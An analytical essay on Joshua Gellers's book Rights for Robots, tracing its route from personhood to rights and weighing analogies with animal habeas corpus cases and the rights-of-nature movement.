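# Joshua Gellers's Rights for Robots and its analogies with animal and environmental law

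## The book's question and its route from personhood to rights

Joshua C. Gellers's *Rights for Robots* examines whether machines could hold rights and how far animal and environmental law helps to answer that question. Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, had worked on environmental rights for about a decade before turning to robots. Routledge published the book open access in October 2020, with a 2021 copyright date.

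Two trends prompted the book's question. Engineers were building robots that look and act more like people, and in 2017 Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for one of them, a humanoid called Sophia. Meanwhile, courts and legislatures had begun to recognise rivers, and in a few cases animals, as holders of rights. If a river can hold rights, being human cannot be a requirement for holding them, which raises the question of what the requirements are.

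Gellers first asks when robots might be eligible for rights, then narrows the question to the conditions under which *some* robots might be eligible for *moral or legal* rights. The word "some" rules out a verdict on machines in general. Gellers defines a robot as any nonhuman mechanical entity that operates under some form of AI, and often uses "AI" and "intelligent machine" as synonyms. Theiteration "moral or legal" distinguishes two kinds of rights that writers on the subject tend to conflate. A moral right is a claim on other people's conduct that holds whether or not any law backs it, while a legal right exists because a legal system recognises it.

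"Eligible" is also a weaker word than "entitled". A forty-year-old who has lived in Ohio since birth is eligible to be president of the United States but isn't entitled to the office. Likewise, showing that a robot could be eligible for rights leaves open whether anyone ought to grant them. Gellers sometimes goes further. In online comments after publication, he described the book as answering yes to both whether robots could have rights and whether they should. The first claim is fairly easy to support, at least for legal rights, and he points to American laws that give delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. The second needs much more argument, and he rests it on environmental thought.

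Gellers combines philosophical analysis with a comparison of court cases and a small set of interviews with robotics experts. He interviewed six experts in Tokyo over two weeks in August 2019, and two more answered his questions by email. Eight people are too few to show what roboticists in general think. Gellers says he is "circumspect about drawing any definitive conclusions" from the interviews, and he uses them as illustration. The roboticists told him, for instance, that their field has no common definition of consciousness, or that nobody understands it well.

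### Properties and relations

The "machine question", named by the philosopher David Gunkel, is whether and how far intelligent machines warrant moral consideration. Most answers take one of two approaches, and Gellers explains the difference using David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. On a properties-based approach, one first determines what an entity is, such as whether it is conscious or rational, and then decides how to treat it. On a relational approach, the obligation arises from meeting the entity and living with it, before anyone has settled what it is.

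In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 works on the subject and found that scholars most often use sentience or consciousness as the criterion for moral consideration. They classed only 23 of the works as mainly social-relational.

Arguments that start from properties can reach different conclusions. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two co-authors argue that robots lack consciousness and so cannot be owed anything, and that people would use robots with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. The philosopher John Danaher also starts from properties, but he argues that because nobody can observe another's mental states, a robot that behaves just like beings that already have moral status should have that status too.

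On the relational side, Mark Coeckelbergh holds that moral consideration grows out of experience in a particular setting. The same humanoid robot may appear as a machine in one context and as a companion in another. Properties still matter for Coeckelbergh, but only as they appear to the people involved. Gunkel goes further, drawing on Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another being. Gunkel holds that this encounter obliges us to respond before we know anything about what goes on inside the other.

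Gellers leans towards this second camp but thinks it underrates features. Researchers have known since the 1990s that people apply social expectations to computers and televisions. People treat Siri differently from a boulder, and this must be partly because of what Siri does. A thing's features shape the encounter, and the encounter gives those features their significance, so any workable approach has to consider both. This position is sensible, but Gellers now has to say how much weight to give features and the encounter, a problem that neither camp had in its pure form.

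### From personhood to a legal relation

In Chapter Two, Gellers maps a chain of concepts that ends in rights. He warns that the links are associations, not causes.

The chain starts with properties, such as sentience or autonomy, and with what Gellers calls relational mechanisms, the ways in which people come to treat a thing as someone. People may project human traits onto it, count it as kin, or believe that it has a spirit. He dwells on Japan, where Shinto belief attributes a spirit to objects, and where people have held funerals for hundreds of defunct Sony robot dogs.

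These inputs bear on personhood, the standing that makes an entity a candidate for rights. Gellers distinguishes four kinds:

- Psychological personhood requires sentience, awareness of one's own mental processes, and intentionality, meaning mental states directed at things in the world.
- Moral personhood requires free will and the capacity to act rationally, so that it makes sense to hold the entity to account.
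- Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights or duties in a legal system.
- Relational personhood consists in being one among others. Anthropologists have described societies, the Classic Maya among them, in which an object can be a person through the part it plays in social life.

The next step is status, which can be moral or legal. A moral agent has duties, and a moral patient is a being to whom others owe at least one duty. Most adults are both, while an infant is only a patient. The matching legal division is between subjects, which can hold rights and obligations, and objects, which people own.

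The last link in the chain comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 sorted what lawyers loosely call "rights" into four relations, each between two parties. If X has a right to vote, Y has a duty not to stop X from voting. If X has only a *privilege* of doing something, Y has no right that X refrain. A *power* is the ability to change someone's legal position, and the person exposed to that change has a *liability*. An *immunity* is protection against such a change, and the other party, who lacks the power to make it, has a *disability*. The philosopher Carl Wellman later worked out moral counterparts to these relations, so the chain can end in moral positions as well as legal ones.

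Hohfeld's scheme is useful here because it requires anyone who says "robots should have rights" to specify which relation they mean, and against whom. But as Gellers stresses, it doesn't determine who can enter into these relations. Hohfeld thought only human beings could.

### A ship as defendant

One of Gellers's examples shows how a thing with no mind can move along this chain. The brig *Malek Adhel* left New York on 30 June 1840 for a trading voyage to Guaymas, on the Gulf of California. Its captain, Joseph Nunez, had a cannon aboard and began stopping other ships in the Atlantic, firing on several. His men brought back a jar of sweetmeats, a dog, and twenty dollars from a Portuguese vessel, the money to pay for the shot he had just fired at it. An American warship seized the brig in Brazil.

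In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the ship under an 1819 anti-piracy statute, although the government admitted that the owners had not authorised the wrongdoing. The court returned the cargo to the owners. Justice Joseph Story explained that admiralty courts often treat the vessel itself as the offender, whatever its owner did, because no other means will suppress the wrong or compensate the victims. He quoted an earlier opinion in which John Marshall granted that "inanimate matter can commit no offence", but reasoned that the crew animate the ship and the master guides the crew, so it is not unreasonable for the ship to bear the consequences.

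The brig has no consciousness or will, so it lacks psychological and moral personhood and is neither a moral agent nor a moral patient. Sailors name ships and call them "she", but Gellers concludes that the judges acted out of practical expediency, not from any belief about what a ship is. On his map, the relevant input is "societal need", which leads to legal personhood and to the status of a subject that a court can proceed against. For the brig, the chain from personhood to rights ends in a liability, which corresponds to the government's power to condemn the ship.

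No right appears in this case. The Court weighed only the interests of human beings, namely the people Nunez had attacked, the captors and the owners. The case is therefore good evidence that a court can treat a mindless thing as a party when that is convenient, but it lends very little support to the idea that such a thing can hold a claim against anybody.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that suits against things do not make those things legal persons, but only let a court reach owners who are absent or unknown. On their view, the 422 casks of wine that the United States sued in 1828 did not become persons. Gellers concedes in a note that Britain and other common-law countries have moved towards this view, while American courts kept the older doctrine that personifies the ship. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets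 and colleagues (2025) argue instead that maritime law personifies the vessel so that there will always be a defendant to sanction. They propose the same for an AI agent that keeps running after its owner has died.

The 1844 case fits neither reading well. Peter Harmony and his fellow owners were known and came to court, and nobody disputed their innocence, but they still lost the brig. That is hard to explain as a way of reaching a missing owner. Yet the penalty did fall on owners. Seizing the funds of an ownerless AI agent might compensate a victim, but it is much less clear whom it would deter.

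A company is a fuller kind of legal person than a ship, since it can own property and make contracts as well as answer for harm. Lawyers disagree about what justifies this status. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) sets out several of the rival justifications and treats the choice among them as relevant to AI. The view that a company is shorthand for agreements among its members is hard to apply to a robot, which has no members. If a company exists simply because a legislature willed it, a robot would need only a legislature's decision to gain the same standing. Gellers places ships closest to a third view, on which a legal person can be distinct from both the human beings around it and the state.

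### What rights are for

Since Hohfeld does not say who can hold a right, Gellers turns to the two main theories of what rights do. Under will theory, a right lets its holder insist on or waive a duty that someone else owes, so only beings capable of such choices can have rights. Under interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to justify placing a duty on others, even if the holder cannot make choices.

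Gellers prefers interest theory. Will theory would return him to the properties debate, because someone would have to decide which mental capacities a being needs to make choices and then detect them in a machine. It also has trouble explaining why infants and people in comas have legal rights, since they cannot exercise choices. A will theorist could still recognize the rights of a robot that argued convincingly for them, and Gellers accepts that such a robot would be a hard case.

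Interest theory has the opposite difficulty, because so many things have interests. Gellers therefore sorts its versions by whether only human interests ultimately count and whether interests belong to individuals or to wholes. Human-centred individualism protects things like personal autonomy and leaves little room for machines. Human-centred holism protects an ecosystem because people need it, which may benefit other beings but gives them no rights of their own. Individualism that extends beyond humans protects any creature whose life can go well or badly. That seems to require sentience, so the detection problem returns.

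The remaining version is non-anthropocentric holism, which considers the interests of a whole, such as the stability of an ecosystem, and values members for their part in it. Gellers thinks this version is the most open to non-living things. In principle, a robot could qualify by contributing to the vitality of a system of people, machines, plants and animals, even if it felt nothing.

This openness creates a problem that Gellers does not address in this chapter. Interest theory assigns a right to the entity whose interest grounds the duty. If that interest belongs to the ecosystem, the natural holder of the right is the ecosystem, and the robot is protected only while it is useful there. This protection is not much like a right of the robot's own, because replacing the robot with a better model would leave the ecosystem no worse off.

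### Two doubtful steps

Gellers's argument from personhood to rights depends largely on his reasons for moving away from properties. He says that philosophers cannot agree on which property matters and that nobody can reliably detect the leading candidates. In his online comments, he called the search "Sisyphean" and cited the problem of other minds, which is that no one can observe another's experience directly.

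These difficulties are real, but they prove less than Gellers needs. The problem of other minds applies to human strangers too, and nobody infers that a stranger's pain is irrelevant to how to treat them. People judge from behaviour and bodily likeness, and accept some risk of error. Danaher's proposal does the same for robots, still requiring the property but relaxing the standard of proof. Relational approaches also face disagreement. Gellers's map lists seven relational mechanisms, from animism to self-realisation, but gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

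Setting consciousness aside could also go badly wrong. Harris and Anthis point out that the artificial minds most at risk of intense suffering on a large scale may look nothing like humans and may exist entirely inside computers. People would not hold funerals for such minds, so an approach that relies on human responses would tend to miss them, which would be a serious failure if they can suffer.

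The argument works better for legal standing. A legislature that wants an AI agent to be able to sign a contract, or to answer for damage, does not first need to know whether it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues take this reasoning to its conclusion. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community confers and can take apart, and they abandon the idea that there is any fact about personhood to discover. Gellers wants his chain to reach moral rights as well, and for those, our inability to tell whether an AI agent is conscious is a reason for caution, which he also recommends, rather than a reason to stop asking.

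The other doubtful step is his claim that all four kinds of personhood are ultimately relational. He argues that the tests for psychological and moral personhood are lists of human traits, so an entity passes to the extent that we can relate to it. Legal personhood goes to whatever it suits humans to recognise. This is a plausible account of how people have granted standing, but it confuses how we recognise a property with the property itself. We may notice an animal's pain because it resembles ours, but the animal would be in pain even if nobody noticed.

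Calling everything relational also doesn't show which entities should have rights, since a boulder stands in relations to people too. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, whose work Gellers discusses, start from a relational view much like Gunkel's and conclude that robots are not the kind of being that could have rights. Gellers calls their reasoning contradictory because they place technology inside human life and then exclude it from the moral circle. He may be right, but they still reached that conclusion from a relational premise, and Gellers himself grants that these relations are "complex, contingent, and culturally determined". He leaves the question of which entities qualify for rights to the multi-spectral framework in his last chapter.

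A harder case for the relational account comes from a contrast Gellers repeats from the legal theorist Visa Kurki, between a rock, which cannot hold rights because of what it is, and a slave, who could not hold them because the law refused. A critic who bases standing on properties can say that the law was wrong about the slave. The relational account bases standing on how a community encounters someone, so it needs some further ground for saying the same when slaveholders hold the power in that community. Gellers acknowledges that power determines who gets recognised, but he does not supply that ground in this chapter.

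## What animal rights theory and court cases offer robots

Gellers looks first to animals for a precedent because more philosophers and lawyers have argued for them than for any other nonhumans. Philosophers developed the modern arguments for animal rights in the 1970s and 1980s, and in the decade before his book appeared, advocates began making these arguments in court in several countries. In Chapter Three, Gellers examines how far they would apply to machines.

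### Sentience, a life of one's own, and a score for autonomy

Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, holds that a being deserves moral consideration if it is sentient, meaning that it can suffer or be happy, because only sentient beings have interests. Gellers treats this as a theory of rights, though Singer demands that people give equal weight to similar interests, whoever has them.

Tom Regan asks for more than sentience. His "subject-of-a-life" is also conscious and has beliefs, desires and a memory, among other things. He argues that any such being has inherent value, which does not depend on its usefulness to others, and therefore has moral rights. Both philosophers rely on what is known as the argument from marginal cases. Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot reason, yet few people would deny them moral consideration, so an inability to reason cannot justify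 excluding animals.

Steven Wise, the litigator behind the Nonhuman Rights Project, inferred from court decisions that when American judges protect dignity, they are really protecting autonomy. He defines "practical autonomy" as a combination of cognitive complexity, intentionality, consciousness and sentience, and scores animals on it from 0.0 to 1.0. On this scale, an animal scoring 0.9 or more has enough practical autonomy for legal rights to bodily integrity and bodily liberty, while one scoring below 0.5 does not.

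Gellers thinks we could apply a scale like this to machines. He pairs it with Kai Chan's (2011) proposal that our duties to an organism should grow with the probability that it is sentient. A robot would get a score, and a cut-off would determine whether it qualified for personhood and, in turn, for rights.

But Wise's score measures how much autonomy an animal has, while Chan's probability is the likelihood that a trait is present at all. A robot with a 60 per cent chance of being sentient may feel nothing. Wise's scale also combines abilities that occur together in great apes but might not in machines. A machine might plan superbly and have no experiences, and a single score would hide that lack of experience, which is the fact that matters.

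### Why Gellers finds the theories of limited use

Gellers makes three objections to animal rights theories. He also raises two of them in Chapter Two, namely the lack of agreement on which property qualifies a being for rights and the problem of other minds. The third is that these theories consider animals individually and ignore the ecosystems they belong to. He adds that the theories are less inclusive than they seem, because animals qualify by resembling humans.

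Gellers's complaint about the focus on individuals is the weakest. Singer leaves ecosystems out because they cannot suffer, and Gellers would have to show that this reason is wrong before counting the omission as a flaw.

Verification is a much harder problem for robots than for animals. Regan could point to the bodies, bodily systems and origin that humans share with other animals as grounds for thinking that a dog's yelp means roughly what a human cry means. A robot shares none of these, and its makers can build it to imitate the yelp. That seems a better reason to doubt the analogy than the lack of consensus among philosophers. Singer and Agata Sagan made a similar distinction in 2009. They wrote that if a robot developed consciousness spontaneously, people would have to take its case for rights seriously, but that a robot designed to mimic consciousness would not have the same claim.

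Machines had already appeared in the animal rights debate as an example of an absurd conclusion. R. G. Frey, who argued against animal rights, warned that if having a good that others can help or harm were enough for having interests, then tractors would have interests too. He also argued that without language there are no beliefs, without beliefs no desires, and without desires no interests. A machine that converses meets the language requirement that, in Frey's view, chimpanzees fail. This doesn't establish that the machine has interests, because Frey makes language necessary for interests, not sufficient.

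Other writers base how we should treat animals on human feeling. Thomas Kelch (1999) argues that compassion should count among the grounds for legal rights, and people get attached to machines too. Gellers asks what would follow for someone who loved their Amazon Alexa and hated all dogs, and concludes that emotion might be necessary for moral consideration but could not be sufficient. Even calling it necessary goes too far, because a stray dog that nobody loves would then have no moral claim on anyone.

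The analogy is still in use. In 2026 the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon published a book presenting robot rights as the next step after animal rights. In a review of the book, *John-Stewart Gordon (2026) The Robot Rights Manifesto*, Seval (2026) writes that the comparison "bears a heavy burden". On Gordon's account, animals entered the moral circle because they can be wronged, but robots will earn personhood because they can reason and act as moral agents. Showing that a robot can reason and act as a moral agent does not establish that it can be wronged.

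### Tommy, 29 cows, Sandra and Chucho

Gellers then compares rulings from four countries. Most of the petitions sought habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge decides whether someone's detention is lawful.

Tommy was a chimpanzee whom the Nonhuman Rights Project found living in a cage in a shed on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, New York. The group argued that chimpanzees are autonomous and self-aware, and are therefore persons for the purposes of the writ of habeas corpus. In 2014 a state appeals court rejected this argument in the case known as *Lavery*, on the ground that a legal person must be able to bear duties as well as rights and that chimpanzees cannot. A second petition also failed, and the litigation ended in 2018 when New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal.

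Gellers concludes that in the United States, proof of impressive mental properties will not be enough to win a robot legal rights. The robot would have to carry out duties and answer for its conduct. Otherwise, people would have to be accountable for it, either through a company formed on its behalf or as guardians who treat it legally as a minor.

The Indian case, *Karnail Singh* (2019), began with truck drivers and conductors convicted of taking 29 cows out of the state of Haryana in breach of a law against cow slaughter. The Punjab and Haryana High Court upheld the convictions but reduced the punishment to time served. It then went beyond the convictions and declared the entire animal kingdom "legal entities having a distinct persona", with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person, and made every citizen of Haryana a guardian of animals. The 104-page judgment draws on Indian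 and American law, Eastern religion, research on animal minds and the constitutional duty of compassion for living creatures.

The judges did not need any of this to decide the drivers' appeal, but they framed it as a declaration and named guardians, so it is more than a passing remark. Gellers concludes that a court considering robots would probably weigh many factors at once, including the sophistication of the technology, local culture and the practical benefits. That is fair, but with so many grounds it is hard to tell which were decisive, or whether a machine lacking half of them would be granted any rights.

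In a case about Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires Zoo, an Argentine federal criminal court wrote at the end of 2014 that animals are subjects of rights. This remark was *dicta*, meaning that it did not decide the case. The court only sent the case to another court for jurisdictional reasons, and it did not grant a writ or order Sandra moved. Newspapers around the world still reported a breakthrough.

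The decisive ruling came in October 2015, when Judge Elena Liberatori, in a separate fast-track action for protecting basic rights, recognised Sandra as a nonhuman person and a subject of rights. Liberatori relied on a panel of experts who testified to Sandra's sentience, and on a French reform that had reclassified some animals from movable property to sentient living beings. Sandra has lived in a Florida sanctuary since 2019.

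Gellers concludes from Liberatori's reasoning that legal categories are human constructions which judges can revise. That is true, but she revised this category on evidence of sentience, and nobody can yet provide such evidence for a robot.

Chucho, a spectacled bear, had been moved from a Colombian nature reserve to the Barranquilla Zoo. In 2017 Judge Luis Armando Tolosa Villabona of the Supreme Court of Justice granted him habeas corpus and ordered his return within 30 days. The judge reasoned that companies hold rights without being alive or sentient, so the law could stop requiring rights holders to bear duties in return and recognise the rights of sentient beings too. He described human society as evolving among "plants, animals and abiotic agents". Gellers sees the phrase "abiotic agents" as a possible basis for robot rights.

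The Supreme Court reversed Tolosa's order a month later, and in January 2020 the Constitutional Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two. Another judge might still borrow the argument in Tolosa's opinion, but the opinion is not binding.

### Rulings since the book

The best-known American case ended in 2022. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years, moved to a sanctuary. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals refused. *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights* (King, 2022) reported the vote as 5–2. The court accepted that elephants are intelligent but said this made no difference. It held that the writ of habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", and that autonomy is not the test.

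The court also feared that a ruling for Happy would lead to similar claims for dogs, pigs and chickens, opening farming, medical research and pet ownership to challenge. It noted that the petition sought to move Happy from one confinement to another, while habeas corpus is meant to secure release. In December 2022 the court denied a motion for reargument.

Colorado's Supreme Court followed in January 2025, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, a case about five elderly African elephants named Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. The vote was 6–0, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Elephants Aren't People and Can't Sue to Leave a Zoo*. The court based its decision on the wording of the state's habeas statute, which covers "any person". The judges read this to mean a human being and left any change to the legislature. They added that they would have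 been unpersuaded even without the statute.

These rulings ended Wise's strategy in two states, for now. A score of 1.0 on his scale would not help a robot in a New York habeas case. The New York judges also wrote that extending legal personhood through the writ "beyond living humans" is not a matter for the courts. Their case did not involve a machine, so it did not settle the question for machines, but a robot's lawyer would have to overcome that statement.

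Ecuador ruled the other way in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey who was taken from the wild at a month old and lived in a woman's home for 18 years. The authorities seized her in 2019 and sent her to a zoo, where she soon died. The woman filed for habeas corpus, and her lawyers said she didn't know the monkey was already dead. A provincial court rejected her petition, quoting the Colombian ruling against Chucho. The country's top court then chose the case to set a binding precedent.

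In *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022), the Constitutional Court of Ecuador ruled seven to two that the rights the 2008 constitution gives to nature can protect a single wild animal, as Inside Climate News reported in *Ecuador's High Court Rules That Wild Animals Have Legal Rights*. Those rights include the rights to exist, to develop innate instincts and to be free from disproportionate cruelty. The court found that the death of Estrellita, the monkey in the case, had violated the rights of nature. It also held that habeas corpus could suit some animal cases and told officials to draft new legislation, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary, *253-20-JH/22 The case of Estrellita*.

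The ruling by Ecuador's Constitutional Court is the strongest for animals so far, and unlike the 2014 remark about Sandra, it binds other courts. The judges started from nature as a whole, as Gellers would like, but insisted that protection should focus mainly on animals' "individuality and intrinsic value" (quoted in the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Ecuador's Constitutional Court Rules Wild Animals Are Subjects of Legal Rights*). The analogy between animals and robots has therefore weakened in the United States, where courts have rejected the argument from mental properties. It is stronger in Ecuador, but only for beings that count as part of nature.

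### Must a rights-holder have duties?

The objection that defeated Tommy's case, that a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties, also has academic defenders. S. M. Solaiman (2017) argues that a legal person must be capable of being a legal subject, which means being able to exercise rights and perform duties, and that exercising rights requires awareness and choice. By this standard, chimpanzees cannot be legal persons, and neither could any present-day robot without awareness.

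Infants are a counterexample to the claim that only those who bear duties can hold rights. They have rights but no duties, and guardians act for them. Judge Wilson, dissenting in the case of Happy the elephant, used this example to argue that his colleagues had confused who can confer rights with who can hold them. In Hohfeld's scheme, a right corresponds to a duty on someone else, so the right-holder need not have any duties. Federal law, for example, forbids people to capture bald eagles but imposes no duties on the eagles.

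The majority in the New York Court of Appeals replied that humans as a species can accept responsibilities, while animals can do so "neither individually nor collectively". Wilson thought this reply failed because, if the duties requirement comes from a social contract, some members of a species cannot agree to it on behalf of the rest.

Wilson's argument is stronger. The *Lavery* ruling was also weaker than it looked. The court had relied on a law dictionary that defined a person as a being with rights *and* duties, but the group's lawyer later showed that the dictionary had misquoted its sources, which said rights *or* duties. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador did not require duties at all, noting that the country's constitution also protects those who cannot take on obligations.

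Gellers welcomes this relaxation, since it would let a robot hold rights as a moral patient. But the argument from infants only removes an objection to robot rights. Infants have rights because things can go well or badly for them, and it is still an open question whether that is true of robots. Guardianship raises the same difficulty. A guardian for Tommy could ask for more space and the company of other chimpanzees, but it is unclear what a guardian for a delivery robot should ask for.

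Machines might meet a strict test that ties rights to the ability to bear duties more easily than animals would. Johannes Marx and Christine Tiefensee (2015) think robots could in theory have both rights and moral agency, whereas domesticated animals have only rights. Lawmakers could also require an AI system to carry insurance or hold funds to cover harm it causes, a requirement that would not make sense for a chimpanzee.

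### The voiceless and the useful

Randall Abate and Jonathan Crowe (2017) place animals in a "community of the voiceless", alongside AI, future generations and natural resources such as rivers. Members of this community cannot defend their interests without legal personhood and a guardian. Some countries already treat natural resources as legal persons because of their inherent value. Animals also have inherent value, and their sentience makes them more like humans than rivers are, so it would be strange to grant legal personhood to rivers but not to animals.

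Gellers thinks robots could use the first half of this argument because they play a part in systems of people, technology and nature. He objects that Abate and Crowe never say what inherent value is, and that they ultimately rely on sentience. The second objection hurts his own case more than theirs, because the argument gives animals a stronger claim than rivers on the basis of sentience, and robots cannot be assumed to be sentient. "Voiceless" is also a poor description of AI systems, since many of them talk fluently, though it is unsettled whether their talk reflects any interests.

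Rafał Michalczak (2017) argues nearly the opposite. He expects software agents to become legal subjects before animals do, because recognising software would serve people, while recognising animals restricts what people may do to them. Recognising software could help settle disputes over trading algorithms or autonomous weapons when nobody can identify who caused the harm.

The American rulings support Michalczak's reasoning. The New York judges openly worried about farmers, researchers and pet owners. Colorado's general statutory definition of a person, quoted in the elephants' case, includes corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity", so a legislature that wanted to make room for an AI system would already have a category for it. His forecast has held up less well elsewhere, since judges in Haryana and Ecuador have already given animals legal recognition. The status he predicts for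 software is closer to that of the brig *Malek Adhel*, a defendant without rights, than to what Tommy's lawyers wanted.

Gellers concludes that the answer to the machine question will probably not come from "the intellectual cage of animal rights". He credits the debate with raising the right questions about how far human interests should set the terms, whether duties matter, which properties count, and how many kinds of entity to include, but it settles none of them. He thinks the model could still be useful if philosophers agreed on a property such as sentience, if society found it convenient to recognise machines, or if Western law accommodated outlooks that start from nature as a whole rather than the individual. The second route would draw more on the legal treatment of ships and companies than on that of animals. Gellers pursues the third, and Estrellita's case is the closest a court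 has since come to it, although a lawyer seeking rights for a robot in Ecuador would first have to persuade the judges that a robot is part of nature.

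## From Christopher Stone's trees to rights for rivers and machines

In Chapter Four, Gellers argues that machines can belong to the environment that the law protects. He starts from the rights of nature, the laws and rulings that treat rivers, forests or whole ecosystems as holders of rights. These have both Indigenous and Western roots. Gellers thinks the most influential Western source is perhaps an essay by Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California. Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) proposed giving legal rights to forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole.

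### Stone's stream and its guardian

On Stone's definition, something has a legal right only if some public body will review actions that threaten that right. To be a holder of rights, it must also be able to start legal action at its own behest, a court must take injury to it into account, and any relief must benefit it.

A polluted stream failed all three. Only a downstream landowner could sue, the court weighed that landowner's losses against the polluter's costs, and the landowner kept any damages. Stone imagines pollution that does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream but only $3,000 to the landowners who sue. If stopping would cost the polluter more than $3,000, it can pay the landowners and keep polluting, and nobody repairs the stream.

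Lawyers speak in court for companies and infants, and they could do the same for a stream. Stone proposed that anyone who thought a natural object was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian for it, as courts do for people who can no longer manage their affairs. He did not think this would prevent all cutting of trees. His precedents included companies and, in a footnote, the brig *Malek Adhel*.

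The Supreme Court was then considering whether the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could sue to stop a development in California's Mineral King Valley. The editors of Stone's law review put the essay in a special issue that Justice William O. Douglas was due to review, so Douglas saw it before the court ruled. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the majority held that the club lacked standing. Douglas dissented and, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, cited Stone in arguing that the valley should be able to sue for its own preservation. His dissent was not binding, but the idea spread. In 2006 Tamaqua Borough in Pennsylvania became the first municipality to pass a rights of nature ordinance, and Ecuador wrote such rights into its constitution two years later.

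Stone matters less to Gellers's case for robots than this history might suggest. Gellers gives him about two pages, mostly as a forerunner of the movement, and bases the chapter's conclusions on later environmental thought and court rulings. Stone's conditions describe what it means to have a right but leave open which things ought to have one. He did see that the question could extend to machines, and in a footnote he trusted readers to work out where his analysis would apply to "humanoids, computers, and so forth".

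Stone returned to machines in a 1987 book, which asked how law and morals should treat robots and AI. The discussion that follows mainly concerns the liability of the manufacturer and of the AI itself, according to Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022). Stone later used AI as an example of an entity with no feelings or interests except in a very thin sense, though he thought a guardian might still speak for it. Gellers quotes Stone's remark that programmers will find it harder to foresee what complex programs produce, and takes it to suggest that people might owe machines respect. But unforeseeable output mainly raises the question of who pays for the damage, and does little to show that a machine has a good of its own.

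Few writers on AI rights besides Gellers had followed Stone's lead. Harris searched the full text of 270 publications from the earlier review by Harris and Anthis. The phrase "environmental ethics" appeared in 49 of them (18.1 per cent) and the title of Stone's essay in 13 (4.8 per cent), while "animal rights" appeared in 88. Harris did not check the hits by hand, so these counts include passing mentions and bibliography entries as well as long discussions.

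### Living things and whole ecosystems

Philosophers who reject a human-centred environmental ethic have mostly taken one of two positions. Biocentrists such as Paul Taylor value living things. Taylor argues that every organism has a good of its own, since a tree can flourish or wither whether or not anyone cares about it. This gives the tree inherent worth and gives people duties towards it. He argues that any goals a machine has come from its makers, so whatever is good for the machine is really good for its makers. He allows that an AI that worked very much like a brain might one day be different, and recommends keeping an open mind.

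Gellers finds this exception odd, because Taylor does not require plants to have brains. The exception would not give machines moral rights anyway. Taylor reserves those for moral agents and thinks only humans qualify, so other living things could have legal rights at most.

Biocentrists also face a dilemma that Kaufman posed in 1994 and that Harris summarises. If plants have interests without minds, then machines have interests too, but if interests require a mind, then plants and ecosystems have none. Taylor could reply that a machine's goals come from somebody else, but this is not very convincing, since a greyhound's good is its own even though breeders gave greyhounds much of their urge to chase.

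Ecocentrists value the whole ecosystem. Aldo Leopold's maxim holds that a thing is right if it helps keep the natural community whole, stable and beautiful, and wrong if it does the opposite. Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher behind deep ecology, used the word "life" loosely enough to include rivers and landscapes, and held that everything from the mole to the mountain has a right to live and flourish. If a mountain has that right, a thing need not be biologically alive to have it. Gellers therefore thinks that ecocentrism can include machines and that biocentrism, apart from Taylor's exception, cannot.

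Gellers admits that getting from mountains to machines takes "some creative interpretation". When the interests of two beings conflict, Naess gives weight to how vital each interest is and how near each being is to us, including emotionally. Gellers suggests that a machine might earn a right to live on these terms if it mattered to a culture, could stop working when threatened, and was lifelike enough for people to care about it. But Naess uses these factors to rank the claims of beings that already have the right, not to determine who has it. They would also favour a robot dog over a river-cleaning machine that nobody has grown fond of, which is a strange result for an ecological ethic.

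Gellers also draws on Warwick Fox, who describes three ways people come to identify with other things. They may see everything as part of one unfolding reality, have personal contact with a thing, or be struck by the fact that it exists. Any of these could include a machine, though the third is broad enough to include anything that exists.

### From non-living nature to manufactured things

Most ecocentrists have the natural world in mind. To include manufactured things, Gellers turns to critical environmental law, a school of legal theory that rejects the sharp division between humans and their environment. In this part of the chapter he relies mainly on Andreas Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos, who describes the world as made up of "assemblages", shifting combinations of people, places, organisms and technology with nothing at their centre. On this view, everything in an assemblage is vulnerable,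 because anything present in the world can be harmed, whether or not it is conscious.

The factual support for the argument comes from writers on the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the period in which human activity dominates the planet's natural processes. If people have altered the climate and the land almost everywhere, it is hard to find any nature that they have not helped to make. The philosopher Steven Vogel concludes that the environment people live in is always a built one. Saskia Vermeylen asks whether a human-centred outlook can last under these conditions, and describes an Amazonian view in which animals are people too, with a human form hidden beneath the body of each species. Gellers concludes from this that the Western conception of the legal person is only one among several.

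New Materialism, a recent movement in philosophy, goes further. Diana Coole and Samantha Frost hold that matter is always more than "mere" matter and that things other than humans can act. Gellers reads this as removing any meaningful distinction between organic and inorganic things.

Gellers does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Moral and legal concern belongs to the environment as a whole, and to its members because of their relations within it.
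2. Some of those members, such as rivers and glaciers, are not alive.
3. So a thing does not have to be alive to deserve concern or to hold rights.
4. No firm line separates the natural environment from the built one, so manufactured things are members too.
5. Intelligent machines are manufactured things that have relations with other members of this environment.
6. So intelligent machines can deserve concern, and the law can treat them as persons when circumstances call for it.

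Premise 4 extends the argument from non-living parts of nature to manufactured things. Someone could accept the first three premises and give rights to glaciers, but still deny them to robots.

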